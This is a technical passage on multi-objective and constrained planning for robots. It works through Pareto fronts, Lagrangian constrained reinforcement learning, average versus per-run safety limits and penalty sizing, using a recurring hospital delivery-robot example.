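| Tasks | Product states | Seconds for one plan within a preference limit | Seconds for the whole front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0075 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 312,500 | 0.475 | 1.98 |
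| 8 | 39,062,500 | 36.5 | 348 |

These times depend on a lower bound for the remaining cost. To get this bound, the planner computes the minimum cost of finishing each remaining task by itself and takes the largest of these costs. Without the bound, computing the front for eight tasks took 1,860 seconds.

Amorese and Lahijanian write that their search for one plan within a preference limit always returns the lowest-cost plan within that limit. But their pseudocode records only the lowest cost at which any path has reached each product state, and it drops later paths that cost more, even if they keep to the preferred order better. This is the same mistake as in the junction example in the previous section, and because of it the search may report failure even when a plan exists. An engineer can check a reported failure by computing the whole front with BOA\*, which keeps both paths.

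### Planning against moving surroundings

In the model so far, only the robot moves. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as a game in which the robot and its surroundings take turns. The planner returns a strategy, which gives the robot an action for each situation and must complete the task safely whatever the surroundings do.

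The robot learns the task from demonstrations and represents it as an automaton with a probability on each step. Steps that people took more often have higher probabilities. The preference cost of a run is −log *P*, where *P* is the product of the probabilities along it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the search can accumulate preference cost step by step, like any other cost.

The safety rule has to come from the designer, because demonstrations of good behaviour don't show what is forbidden. In one test, Watanabe and colleagues gave the learner five demonstrations of a robot reaching a charging station. If the robot got wet on the way, it had to dry off before charging. When set to simplify the automaton aggressively, the learner retained the goal of reaching the charging station but lost the drying rule.

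One way to add a safety rule to a learned automaton is to delete unsafe steps after learning and rescale the remaining probabilities. Another is to apply the rule throughout learning and block any simplification that would merge states with different safety histories. In a comparison, both methods gave safe automata, but the average error in the probabilities was about 22 times larger with the first. Deleting steps after learning can therefore distort the learned preferences even though it makes the plan safe.

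To compute the front, the algorithm stores at each state the pairs of costs that the robot can guarantee not to exceed from there. It starts with (0, 0) at the finish and infinity everywhere else, and works backwards in rounds:

- Where the robot moves next, it can choose, so the algorithm takes the union of what its actions can guarantee and drops dominated pairs.
- Where the surroundings move next, the robot has to be ready for every move, so the algorithm takes the intersection.

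The rounds end when nothing changes. In Watanabe and colleagues' small example, one move by the surroundings leaves the robot with costs of (5, 5), and another lets it choose between (1, 10) and (10, 1). Before the surroundings move, the robot can guarantee (5, 10) or (10, 5), found by taking the larger of each cost over the two cases. If the surroundings can trap the robot in a loop from some state, the cost of that state stays infinite, and the robot avoids it if it can.

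Points on this front are upper bounds on cost, so actual costs may be lower. In one experiment, an underwater vehicle had to catch a moving school of fish and find a shipwreck while avoiding another vehicle. One strategy guaranteed an energy cost of at most 40 and a preference cost of at most 40.72, while another guaranteed at most 59 and 20.01, respectively. In 1,000 simulated runs where the surroundings' moves were chosen at random, the vehicle always completed the task and stayed within the bounds.

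In another experiment, a robot arm made cocktails next to a person who could borrow its bottles. One strategy guaranteed a distance cost of at most 4.41. The actual cost was 3.44 when the person didn't interfere, so allowing for interference raised the bound by 28 percent. In one run, the arm moved a bottle closer before it was needed, to save travel if the person borrowed another one.

The guarantee depends on the person following the rules of the game. The person could not interfere while the arm was holding something, could not borrow the same bottle twice, and had to return a borrowed bottle within two robot actions. A hospital planner might similarly assume that nobody leaves a bed across the corridor for more than a minute, and the guarantee no longer applies if somebody leaves one there for an hour. An engineer should log every time such an assumption fails, because the strategy may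 then break its bounds even if the software has no fault.

Computing the fronts took between 210 and 1,627 seconds on a laptop. The largest game had 39,619 product states and almost 1.4 million transitions. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the game and conclude that the whole computation takes polynomial time. However, the time each round takes also depends on how many pairs the algorithm stores. Their method also works when the robot's surroundings never move, so it could be run on the chain of twenty junctions from the previous section, where the front alone has more than a million points.

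### Several robots

A plan for several robots contains a path for each, and the robots must not collide. In *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Ren, Rathinam and Choset (2021) avoid searching through all the robots' joint positions from the start. Their method first computes each robot's Pareto front as if it were alone, then combines the paths from these fronts in every possible way. It checks each combination for conflicts, where two robots are in the same place at the same time or swap places along the same edge.

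If two robots conflict, the method splits the problem into two branches. One bans the first robot from that place at that time, and the other bans the second robot. In each branch, it recomputes the banned robot's front and continues. It drops a combination when a finished team plan is at least as good on every objective. Ren and his co-authors prove that this finds the whole front.

One weakness is that the number of starting combinations grows exponentially with the number of robots. If ten robots each have four routes on their own fronts, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations before the first conflict check. Adding up costs across the team also hides who bears the risk. The total is ten contacts whether two robots make five each or one robot makes all ten, so a hospital that wants to protect every corridor needs a separate limit for each one.

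A fleet that takes orders all day is also harder to plan for because its costs vary with the orders. In *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2024) look for a small set of policies for running the fleet whose results people could tell apart despite this variation. They start with the extreme weights and repeatedly try a new weight in the middle of the largest gap between average costs. They keep the resulting policy only if its costs over 20 simulated order sequences differ clearly from those of the others.

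In one example, four robots handled 100 deliveries while trading speed against traffic through areas where people didn't want robots. The method could try at most ten weights and returned nine policies. The largest gap between them was 0.25 on a scaled measure, compared with 0.37 for evenly spaced weights. Many of the evenly spaced weights gave overlapping results. Because the method uses weighted sums, it still misses unsupported plans.

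In a week of 350 trips, the hospital robot averages 1.75 contacts on route B and 0.35 on route C. If contacts are independent, about 17 percent of weeks on B and 70 percent of weeks on C have none. Weekly counts vary enough that a manager comparing one week of each route could easily see no difference, although B has five times as many contacts in the long run.

### Hard limits before the choice

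When speed and safety are the only two objectives, the fastest plan on a Pareto front is always the most dangerous one on it, because it would dominate any plan that was both slower and more dangerous. In *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024), where a team collects rewards and may lose robots, the plan on the front with the highest expected reward also has the fewest expected survivors. A front does not rank such plans below the safest ones.

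Designers should therefore remove plans that break a hard limit before a person or rule chooses from the front. In the hospital example, a limit of five contacts removes plan A. Sometimes a limit is missing because the designer has turned it into a cost. Ren and his co-authors mention an earlier multi-robot method that treats collisions between robots as an objective, so its front can include plans in which robots collide. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's experiments, a late delivery adds a large cost but remains possible, so some of the policies they offer may miss deadlines.

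The order of the steps also matters when a rule chooses the plan automatically. One popular rule picks the knee of the front, the point after which further gains on one objective require large losses on the other. In the hospital example, the knee is C, because E takes much longer and avoids hardly any more contacts.

A common way to compute the knee is to rescale both costs to run from 0 to 1, draw a straight line between the two ends of the front and take the point furthest below it. In the hospital example, this gives C. Adding the shortcut through the waiting room distorts this calculation in the same way it distorted the rescaled weights earlier, and the knee becomes A. Applying the limit of five first removes both the shortcut and A, so the knee is C again.

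Choosing the knee this way is equivalent to using a weighted sum, because points at the same distance from a straight line have the same weighted score. It can never pick B while A and C are both available. If the laboratory has a deadline of 95 seconds, the designer must also apply that limit before finding the knee, because the knee of the full front is C, which takes 100 seconds. Once both limits are applied, only B remains.

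### How people choose

Many Pareto fronts have too many points for a person to read through. Designers can give people controls for searching the front, show them a few alternatives, or ask them to compare plans in pairs.

Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, had 24 people try four interfaces for choosing a robot's path. The Pareto front contained paths that traded off length, exposure to enemies and distance from obstacles. In three of the interfaces, participants set a mix of "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" by blending them like paints on a palette, moving three sliders, or pointing to a place in a coloured triangle. The program then highlighted the path on the front that best matched the mix. In the fourth, participants drew a path themselves.

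With all three mixing interfaces, participants matched the requested mix with at least 90 percent accuracy. The palette and the sliders were quicker and took less effort than the triangle, and drawing a path did worst. These results show that people can enter a trade-off somebody else has described, but the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The interfaces also allowed a mix with no "safely" in it, so a designer would have to remove unsafe paths beforehand.

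Seeing a few alternatives helps people a great deal in judging a plan that a robot proposes. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) reports an experiment with a delivery robot that had to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a price in dollars for each objective and had to say whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. Half the plans were the best available, and the other half came from a robot with different priorities.

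A control group of 49 people saw the plan and its costs. Another 50 also saw one to three alternatives from the front, with an explanation of how each was better and worse than the chosen plan. For example, the robot might have rejected a route that was five minutes shorter but had 0.4 more expected collisions. Seeing alternatives made the odds of a correct answer about 3.8 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1).

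The fitted model from the experiment gives these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| | Plan fits the given prices | Plan does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| No alternatives shown | 68% | 44% |
| Alternatives shown | 89% | 75% |

Without alternatives, people missed more than half of the plans that didn't fit. They were about as confident in their answers as when the plan did fit, so a manager's confidence is a poor sign that a plan is right. The participants were given their preferences, as in Shaikh and Goodrich's study, and people who are unsure of their own priorities might do worse.

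Sukkerd and colleagues also have a useful way of picking the alternatives. For each objective, they set a limit somewhat better than the current plan's value and search for the best plan within it. If the hospital robot proposes C, searching for the plan with the fewest contacts that takes at most 90 seconds gives B, which no weighted sum returns. The improvement has to be large enough to notice, because an alternative that saves one second isn't very informative.

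Pairwise questions suit people who find it hard to state a trade-off. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), participants wrote traffic rules for a robot and then repeatedly chose between two paths on a map. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that such methods usually assume a person's preference is a weighted sum. Under that assumption, each answer narrows the range of possible weights. A ward manager's weight must be above 4.44 if they prefer C to A, and below 75 if they prefer C to E.

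But suppose the manager's favourite is B. No weight ranks B above both A and C, so software that expects occasional mistakes may dismiss one of the manager's answers as an error. When answers conflict like this, the engineer should show the manager the shortlist before concluding that the manager was careless. Botros and colleagues describe an earlier method that moves step by step along the front in the direction a user prefers. It also works on fronts with dents, but it has to solve new planning problems while the user waits.

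*Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (2024) describes a method for when nobody is available to choose a plan once the front is ready. The user describes a preferred region of trade-offs in advance, giving its centre and spread, and the robot looks for a point on the front that fits it. The user cannot know beforehand which trade-offs are possible, so the region may lie far from anything the robot can do. The region also does not replace a hard limit.

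### When a front is not worth computing

A front is most useful when the problem is new and a person has time to look at the result. Jakob and Blume argue that computing one makes little sense for tasks that an automated system repeats all day with small changes. Their examples include planning collision-free paths for industrial robots and scheduling jobs on a computer network, where new events force a new schedule before anyone could study the last one. For such tasks, people usually know from experience which part of the front they want.

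Another reason to avoid a full front is that it gets harder to compute and read as the number of objectives grows. If five plans are enough to draw the front for two objectives, the same level of detail takes 5ᵏ⁻¹ plans for *k* objectives, or 625 for five. At one minute per plan, computing them takes more than ten hours. People can read a front with three objectives from a plot, but Jakob and Blume consider reading one with about five or more a job for experienced experts. They suggest combining objectives that rarely conflict. A designer who does this should keep the dangers separate, so that a saving in battery use cannot hide an increase in falls.

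For routine work, Jakob and Blume recommend computing a front once for a representative task and using it to set weights and thresholds. The hospital could compute its front when it installs the robot, agree on a limit of five contacts and a deadline, and let the robot search within those limits on every trip. The hospital would need a new front when a corridor closes permanently or a new door opens, because the old one would no longer show what it gives up by setting those limits.

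## Limits on the average and limits on every run

The hospital has agreed on a limit of five contacts per thousand trips, but it must still decide whether the limit applies to each trip or only to the average over all trips. If the limit applies to each trip, the robot takes B, at 90 seconds. If it applies only to the average, the mixture of A and C described earlier is faster, at 82.2 seconds, but the four trips in nine that use A have twice the allowed contact rate.

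Most methods that learn under limits control only the average across runs, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong note in *SB-TRPO* (2025). A designer who wants to protect people on every trip needs a limit that applies to each one.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a model of decisions under chance. It lists the states the robot can be in and the actions it can take. For each state and action, it gives a reward and the probability of each next state. A policy π tells the robot which action to take in each state, or gives the probabilities with which to draw one at random. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit:

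maximise E[ Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ *c*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, so the limits do not bound the cost of any single run. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later events count for less. This is a poor fit for safety costs because, with γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

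To solve such a problem, algorithms usually move the limit into the score. For the hospital, with time to minimise, the result is

*L*(π, λ) = expected seconds + λ × (expected contacts − 5)

This is the Lagrangian, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, it ranks policies exactly as the weighted sum with *w* = λ does, because the term −5λ is the same for every policy. But here the algorithm sets the weight, using the limit the designer supplied.

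### Adjusting the multiplier

The algorithm starts with λ at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Find the policy with the lowest *L* at the current λ.
2. Run it for a while and measure the average number of contacts.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (measured contacts − 5), or with zero if that is negative.

The step size η sets how strongly λ reacts. With η = 0.5 and perfect measurements, the hospital robot begins like this:

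| Period | λ at the start | Route | Contacts above or below the limit | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | +5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | A | +5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | C | −4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | A | +5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | C | −4 | 3.5 |

From period 3 on, the routes repeat every nine periods in the order C, A, C, A, C, A, C, C, A. Each cycle has four periods on A and five on C, so the update produces the right mixture without anyone having to calculate it.

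However, λ never settles. If an engineer stops the algorithm after period 3 and keeps λ at 3.0, the robot takes A on every trip and makes twice the permitted number of contacts. If the engineer stops it after period 4, the robot takes C on every trip, which is well within the limit but 18 seconds slower than the mixture.

The algorithm also needs far more data than a hospital can provide. At 50 trips a day, a thousand trips take 20 days, and even then the count is a rough estimate. Engineers therefore usually run these updates in a simulator.

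### When a weight can replace a limit

For any λ, the lowest value of *L* is no higher than the time of the best policy within the limit, because that policy has at most five contacts and so the λ term cannot raise its score. Each λ therefore gives a lower bound on that best time. The duality gap is the difference between the highest such bound and the best time.

The highest bound is 82.2 seconds, reached at λ = 40/9 (about 4.44), where A and C score the same. If the robot must commit to one route, its best time within the limit is 90 seconds, which leaves a gap of 7.8 seconds. The straight line through A and C passes below B by the same amount. If the robot may choose its route at random, its best time within the limit falls to 82.2 seconds and the gap disappears.

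Convex problems have no duality gap if some plan meets the limits with room to spare, so some weight gives the same best score as the limit. Planning with random outcomes is generally not convex in the policy, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is still zero when policies may be random. The theorem requires bounded rewards and a policy that meets every limit with room to spare.

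The proof uses a policy's occupation measure, which is how often the robot is in each state and takes each action there, with later visits counted less. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these frequencies. Any mixture of two policies' frequencies also belongs to some third policy, whose reward and costs are the same mixture of the two policies' rewards and costs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limits, and Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits trace the same Pareto front.

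Route B is no exception, because the mixture of A and C dominates it once the robot may mix routes.

A neural network that can closely imitate any policy leaves only a small gap. But *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap returns when the limit has to hold for a range of possible models. If the hospital knows only that crowding will be somewhere between light and heavy, and wants the limit to hold across that range, it can't count on a weight to enforce the limit.

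Even with no gap, the right weight does not identify the right policy, because at λ = 40/9 always taking A, always taking C and every mixture of the two have the same score. The shares come from the limit of 5. If *p* is the share of trips on A, then 10*p* + (1 − *p*) = 5, so *p* is 4/9.

A robot can meet a limit on its average contact rate and still exceed that rate during the day. Suppose the limit is five contacts per thousand trips, and half the trips run at night through empty corridors, with no contacts. The daytime trips could then have ten contacts per thousand and the average would still be five, though everyone the robot meets faces double the agreed rate. Separate limits for day and night would prevent this.

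### A task that no fixed weights can produce

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a tie like this makes the whole approach fail. A robot monitors two regions with a central area between them. From the centre it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre.

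One solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which gives each of the three places a third of the robot's time. Suppose a designer tries to produce this behaviour with weights by giving a reward of 1 for each step in the centre, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2.

- If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the centre whenever it can. It spends half its time there, which leaves only half for two regions that need two thirds.
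- If either weight is above 1, the robot settles in the region with the higher weight and neglects the other.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every step earns the same, so every policy ties, including those that never visit region 2.

A problem with a single weighted reward always has a best policy that chooses no actions at random, but a problem with limits may need a random policy. In that case, the random policy's weighted reward can at best equal that of other policies that break the limits.

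While the robot neglects region 1, the update raises λ₁ until the robot goes there, and λ₂ works the same way. Each policy along the way breaks a limit, but the averages over time meet all the limits. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages do so with probability 1, under conditions much like those for the zero gap. The average reward comes within η*B*²/2 of the best possible, where *B* bounds how far any single reward can be from its requirement. This guarantee covers a robot that keeps updating λ while it works, but not the usual practice of training a policy, freezing it and installing it.

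One remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the algorithm draws multipliers at random and learns a policy that takes them as inputs along with the robot's position. During operation, the robot keeps updating the multipliers, which track how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. In a test where the robot had to spend 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

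Most multiplier methods instead retrain one policy a little after each change in λ, so the policy lags behind λ. In the three-place problem, one multiplier passed 1 at around training run 382,000, but the policy did not switch until around run 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) damps these swings with a controller that estimates disturbances. Its tests were all in simulation.

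If the model is small and its probabilities are known, an engineer can avoid multipliers by using the occupation measures to write the task as a linear program. Standard software can solve this program exactly, and the solution includes the probabilities for any random choices the policy makes.

### What the limit covers

Let *X* be the total cost of one run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) compares several limits on *X*. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds limits on single steps.

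| Limit on | Formula | Example for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| the expected total | E[*X*] ≤ *b* | an average of 5 contacts per 1,000 trips |
| the probability | Pr(*X* > *b*) ≤ α | any contact at all on at most 1 trip in 200 |
| the expected excess | E[max(0, *X* − *b*)] ≤ β | average energy drawn from the battery reserve |
| every step | cost at each step ≤ *b* | never above 0.5 metres per second near a person |
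| the worst case | *X* ≤ *b* on every run that can occur | never more than one full battery per trip |

The same robots can rank differently under these limits. Suppose two robots each average four contacts with people per thousand trips. The first touches one person on each of four trips, and the second touches four people on a single trip. Their expected totals are equal. The second robot does better under a limit on the probability of any contact, because it has contact on one trip instead of four. The first does better under a limit on the expected excess over one contact per trip, because it never has more than one.

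A more common mistake is to confuse a limit on each step with a limit on the whole run. A robot that spends exactly one step of every 100-step trip too close to somebody is safe in 99 percent of its steps, yet none of its trips is safe from start to finish. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a chance constraint with a time average of this kind, because learning algorithms handle averages more easily, and notes that meeting the average is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

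A stricter limit on the average fixes this. The probability of at least one unsafe step in a trip is never more than the sum of the probabilities for each step. If the hospital wants 99.5 percent of trips to be safe throughout, it can require the robot to be safe in 99.995 percent of steps, since 100 × 0.00005 = 0.005. This guarantees the hospital's target but can also reject robots that meet it. A robot that stays too close for ten steps in a row on one trip in 1,000 averages 0.01 unsafe steps per trip, so it exceeds the limit of 0.005 even though 99.9 percent of its trips are safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a well-chosen limit on an expected total can imply the chance constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

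Worst-case limits suit quantities the robot controls and can measure, such as battery use. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines them as requiring the total to stay below the threshold with probability 1. No route in the hospital meets such a limit on contacts, because even route E has some. A robot under a worst-case limit must also track what it has used, because the same detour may be fine with 60 percent of the battery left and forbidden with 30 percent. Jiang and colleagues therefore add the cost so far to the state.

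### Small risks over many trips

A limit on probability means little until somebody says how many trips it covers. If each trip has a 5 in 1,000 chance of a contact, and trips are independent, the chance of at least one contact in 200 trips is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.63

The robot makes 200 trips in four days. If expected contacts are treated as probabilities, the chance of at least one contact in that time on the other routes is 87 percent for A, 18 percent for C and 4 percent for E. If the hospital wants that chance to be at most 5 percent, each trip may carry a risk of at most about 0.26 in 1,000, which only E achieves. Over a full year of 18,250 trips, even E has a 97 percent chance of at least one contact.

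Contacts may also come in clusters, for example when a faulty sensor goes unnoticed for a morning. The chance of a period with no contacts is then higher than these figures, but the periods that do have contacts have more of them. An engineer can check whether logged contacts cluster by day, corridor or robot.

### How large a penalty must be

A designer can also leave the limit out of the search and penalise violations heavily enough that the planner avoids them. The weight needed depends on the shape of the penalty.

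The soft constraint described earlier adds a fixed number of seconds for each contact above five, and B wins whenever that number is above 6. No weighted sum can return B, but this penalty can because it doesn't reward C for its four contacts below the limit.

A smooth penalty never quite enforces the limit. Suppose the robot can also vary its speed, and near the limit of five contacts each extra contact saves 4 seconds. If the penalty is ρ times the square of the overrun, it rises at a rate of 2ρ times the overrun per extra contact. The robot speeds up until this rate equals the 4 seconds saved, which happens at an overrun of 2/ρ. It ends up at 7 contacts for ρ = 1, 5.2 for ρ = 10 and 5.02 for ρ = 100. *CSPO* (2026) points out that smooth penalties generally match the limit exactly only as ρ goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink at the limit can do so at a finite ρ.

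For states the robot must never enter, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula. An unsafe state traps the robot and costs it *C* at every step from then on. Let *H* be the largest number of steps between the moment an accident becomes unavoidable and the accident itself. A robot that takes the unsafe action earns at most *r*_max for *H* steps before the penalty starts, and one that stays safe earns at least *r*_min forever. The safe action is always better if

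*C* > (*r*_max − *r*_min) / γᴴ − *r*_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, *C* must exceed 0.11 when *H* is 10, 1.7 when it is 100 and 151 when it is 500. A heavy vehicle with a long stopping distance therefore needs a much larger penalty than a slow cart. The formula assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that a safe action exists. In the hospital every route carries some risk, so a huge penalty would only make the robot choose E, or stay parked if that is allowed.

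Jiang and colleagues derive a penalty for limits on probability. They subtract λ times the run's total cost from the reward of any run whose cost exceeds *b*. Let *R* be the best average reward with no limit and *R*₀ the best when every run stays within the limit. The policy that earns *R*₀ never pays a penalty, so the best penalised policy must score at least *R*₀. Its average reward before penalties is at most *R*, so it can lose at most *R* − *R*₀ to them. Every violating run costs more than *b*, which gives

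Pr(*X* > *b*) ≤ (*R* − *R*₀) / (λ*b*)

Suppose *R* is 100, *R*₀ is 60 and *b* is 2. A λ of 2,000 is then enough to keep violations to one run in 100, and a λ of 20,000 is enough to keep them to one in 1,000. Smaller penalties may also work, since the bound is conservative. As λ goes to infinity, the limit becomes a worst-case limit.

*CSPO* notes that when a robot learns by trial and error, very large penalties make the estimates that guide each update noisier and can make the robot too cautious. In a grid world with lava, *ROSARL* (2023) found that large penalties slowed learning, while small ones led to unsafe behaviour. Its method also learned a larger penalty when the robot was more likely to slip.

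No single penalty multiplier suits every task, either. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the highest that kept the average final reward above 75 percent of its level without a penalty. The highest was 1 in a simple grid task, 10 in two other tasks, including one with a simulated car, and 30 in two more. The multiplier found for a simulated four-legged robot would have pushed the reward in the grid task below the 75 percent threshold.

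*Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines when a penalty gives the same solutions as a hard limit. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that a large enough finite penalty does, unless the algorithm also rewards the robot for acting randomly, as some popular learning algorithms do to keep it exploring. With that reward, raising the penalty can make the probability of failure as low as the designer wants, but the policy remains only approximately safe.

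### How often trained robots break the limits

Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero and trained simulated robots with eleven methods, for 20 million steps each. The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tests in which a robot must reach goals, push objects or run while avoiding hazards or keeping to a speed limit. For six of the methods, the table gives the share of episodes (single runs of a task) at the end of training that had no violations. The safe reward is the average reward when episodes with a violation count as zero.

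| Method | Car driving in a circle: safe episodes | Safe reward | Car reaching goals: safe episodes | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 66% | 1.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 7.5 | 45% | 1.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 75% | 0.23 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 82% | −0.73 |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 0.54 | 89% | −1.9 |
| CUP | 75% | 7.1 | 15% | 0.93 |

The two methods with "Lagrangian" in their names adjust a multiplier. With a limit of zero, the measured cost can never fall below the limit, so the multiplier can rise but never come down. If the multiplier starts too low, the robot may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, the robot stays too cautious.

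CPO and C-TRPO only reduce cost whenever they are over the limit, which takes up much of their training on hard tasks. In the goal task, cars trained with these methods had the highest share of safe episodes but earned negative rewards. SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues' own method, requires each update to achieve 75 percent of the cost reduction available in one small step, and uses the remaining freedom to improve task performance. This gives more useful behaviour, but a third of its episodes in the goal task still included a violation. On the four pushing and goal tasks, no method kept more than 93 percent of episodes free of violations.

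Safety Gymnasium experiments often allow an average cost of 25 per episode, a standard that can hide how many episodes are unsafe. SB-TRPO averaged 18 in the car's goal task, well within that limit, though one episode in three was unsafe. The unsafe episodes alone averaged about 53. An engineer told that a method "satisfies the constraint" should ask for the share of runs without a violation as well as the average.

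Raising the limit from 0 to 15 made the older methods less safe on the easier tasks without increasing their reward much. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards while the robot is in use, because part of the remaining risk comes from noisy estimates and rare violations that affect every method.

### Staying within limits during training

All those violations happened in a simulator and hurt nobody, but a robot that learns in a real building needs limits that hold while it is still learning.

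*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that, at each update, moves the policy as close to the best direction for the task as it can while meeting a condition designed to keep the policy within the limit. If training starts with a safe policy, then with high probability any overrun stays below a fixed margin, and tightening the limit by that margin removes the overrun. If training starts with an unsafe policy, the overrun shrinks towards the margin. The margin depends on systematic errors in the estimates and on the number of trial runs per update.

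The theorem requires about four billion runs per update for a policy with 10,000 adjustable parameters, estimates between −1 and 1, a sampling error of 0.01 and a 5 percent chance of failure over 1,000 updates. The practical version uses estimates that take far less computation, but it doesn't meet all of the theorem's assumptions. Still, the policies it trained in simulation worked on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training.

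Another approach gives the robot a cautious policy to fall back on. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) describes one such method, SOOPER, in which the robot keeps a running total of the cost in each run. Before each action, it adds to this total a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead. With a budget of 5 and a running total of 2, the robot may take an action with an estimate of 2.5 but not one with an estimate of 3.2.

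Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. They assume smooth dynamics with known bounds, a learned model with reliable error estimates, and a fallback policy that is safe from the start. SOOPER beat the methods they compared it with on safety and reward, and they also tested it on real hardware.

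*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) extended such guarantees to several objectives. Its method uses a smoothed version of the weighted maximum and, with high probability, never violates a constraint during learning. It assumes that the number of states is finite and that the designer already has a policy whose costs are known and strictly within the limits.

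"Zero violation" has a particular meaning here. Before each episode, the method computes a pessimistic bound *u* on the cost of the policy it wants to try. If *u* is above the limit *b*, it runs the known safe policy, with cost *s*, with probability

ψ = (*u* − *b*) / (*u* − *s*)

and the new policy otherwise. The expected cost is then at most *b*. If the hospital used E as the safe policy and wanted to try a new route that might have up to 12 contacts, ψ would be 7/11.8, or 59 percent. The robot would take the new route on the other 41 percent of trips, and people along it could face more than twice the limit. The expected cost stays within the limit every time the method chooses a policy this way, but a single run can exceed it, as with the mixture of A and C. The method also covers limits on single steps, but these too apply to the expected cost.

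Li and colleagues also point out that removing forbidden plans from a finished Pareto front can leave out permitted plans that should be on it. Suppose route D is missing from the front only because routes B and C dominate it, and both cross an isolation ward that robots must not enter. Removing B and C from the finished front does not bring D back. Filtering afterwards works when the limit is on one of the objectives in the front, because any plan that dominates a permitted one is then also permitted. For other limits, the planner has to remove the forbidden plans before it computes the front.

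The method learns faster when the known safe policy is further below the limit. One term in the error bound grows with 1/(*b* − *s*)², so a safe policy with 4.5 contacts instead of 0.2 makes that term about 92 times as large. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its costs, the robot can first run it repeatedly to measure them. If the designer knows no safe policy, the robot has to search for one and may break the limits while searching. Li and colleagues bound the total violation by a constant that does not grow with the length of later training, but in a hospital the search would still have to be done in a simulator.

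## When the limits leave no action: infeasible, frozen and deadlocked robots

A planner with hard limits may return no plan, or may keep the robot safe by leaving it parked in a corridor, whereas a planner that uses a weighted sum always returns some plan, however dangerous. A nurse waiting for a delivery sees a stopped robot in either case, but an engineer can usually use the logs to tell the causes apart.

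| Failure | What happened | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible task | No plan meets the limits | The planner reports no solution before the robot moves, and again on every retry |
| Dead end | The robot followed an admissible plan into a state with no safe action | A run of successful solutions, often ending in hard braking, then "infeasible" while the robot is moving |
| Freezing | The robot is safe but makes no progress | Every solution succeeds, but the commanded speed is near zero and the distance to the goal stays the same |
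| Deadlock | Several robots block one another | Two or more robots freeze at the same time, each held back by a limit that involves another robot |

### Infeasible tasks

In the hospital example, a limit of 0.1 contacts per thousand trips rules out every route, because even route E averages 0.2. Searching longer won't help. Only a graph search can prove that no route meets the limit, so the log should record whether the planner ran out of paths or out of time.

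When there are several limits, the engineer can remove one at a time and search again. Suppose the robot has a deadline of 95 seconds, a limit of 4 contacts and a battery limit that every route meets. Without the battery limit there is still no plan. Without the deadline the planner returns C, and without the contact limit it returns A, so the deadline and the contact limit conflict. This test fails if two unrelated pairs of limits conflict, because removing any single limit still leaves one conflict.

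### Dead ends and braking distance

Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance is

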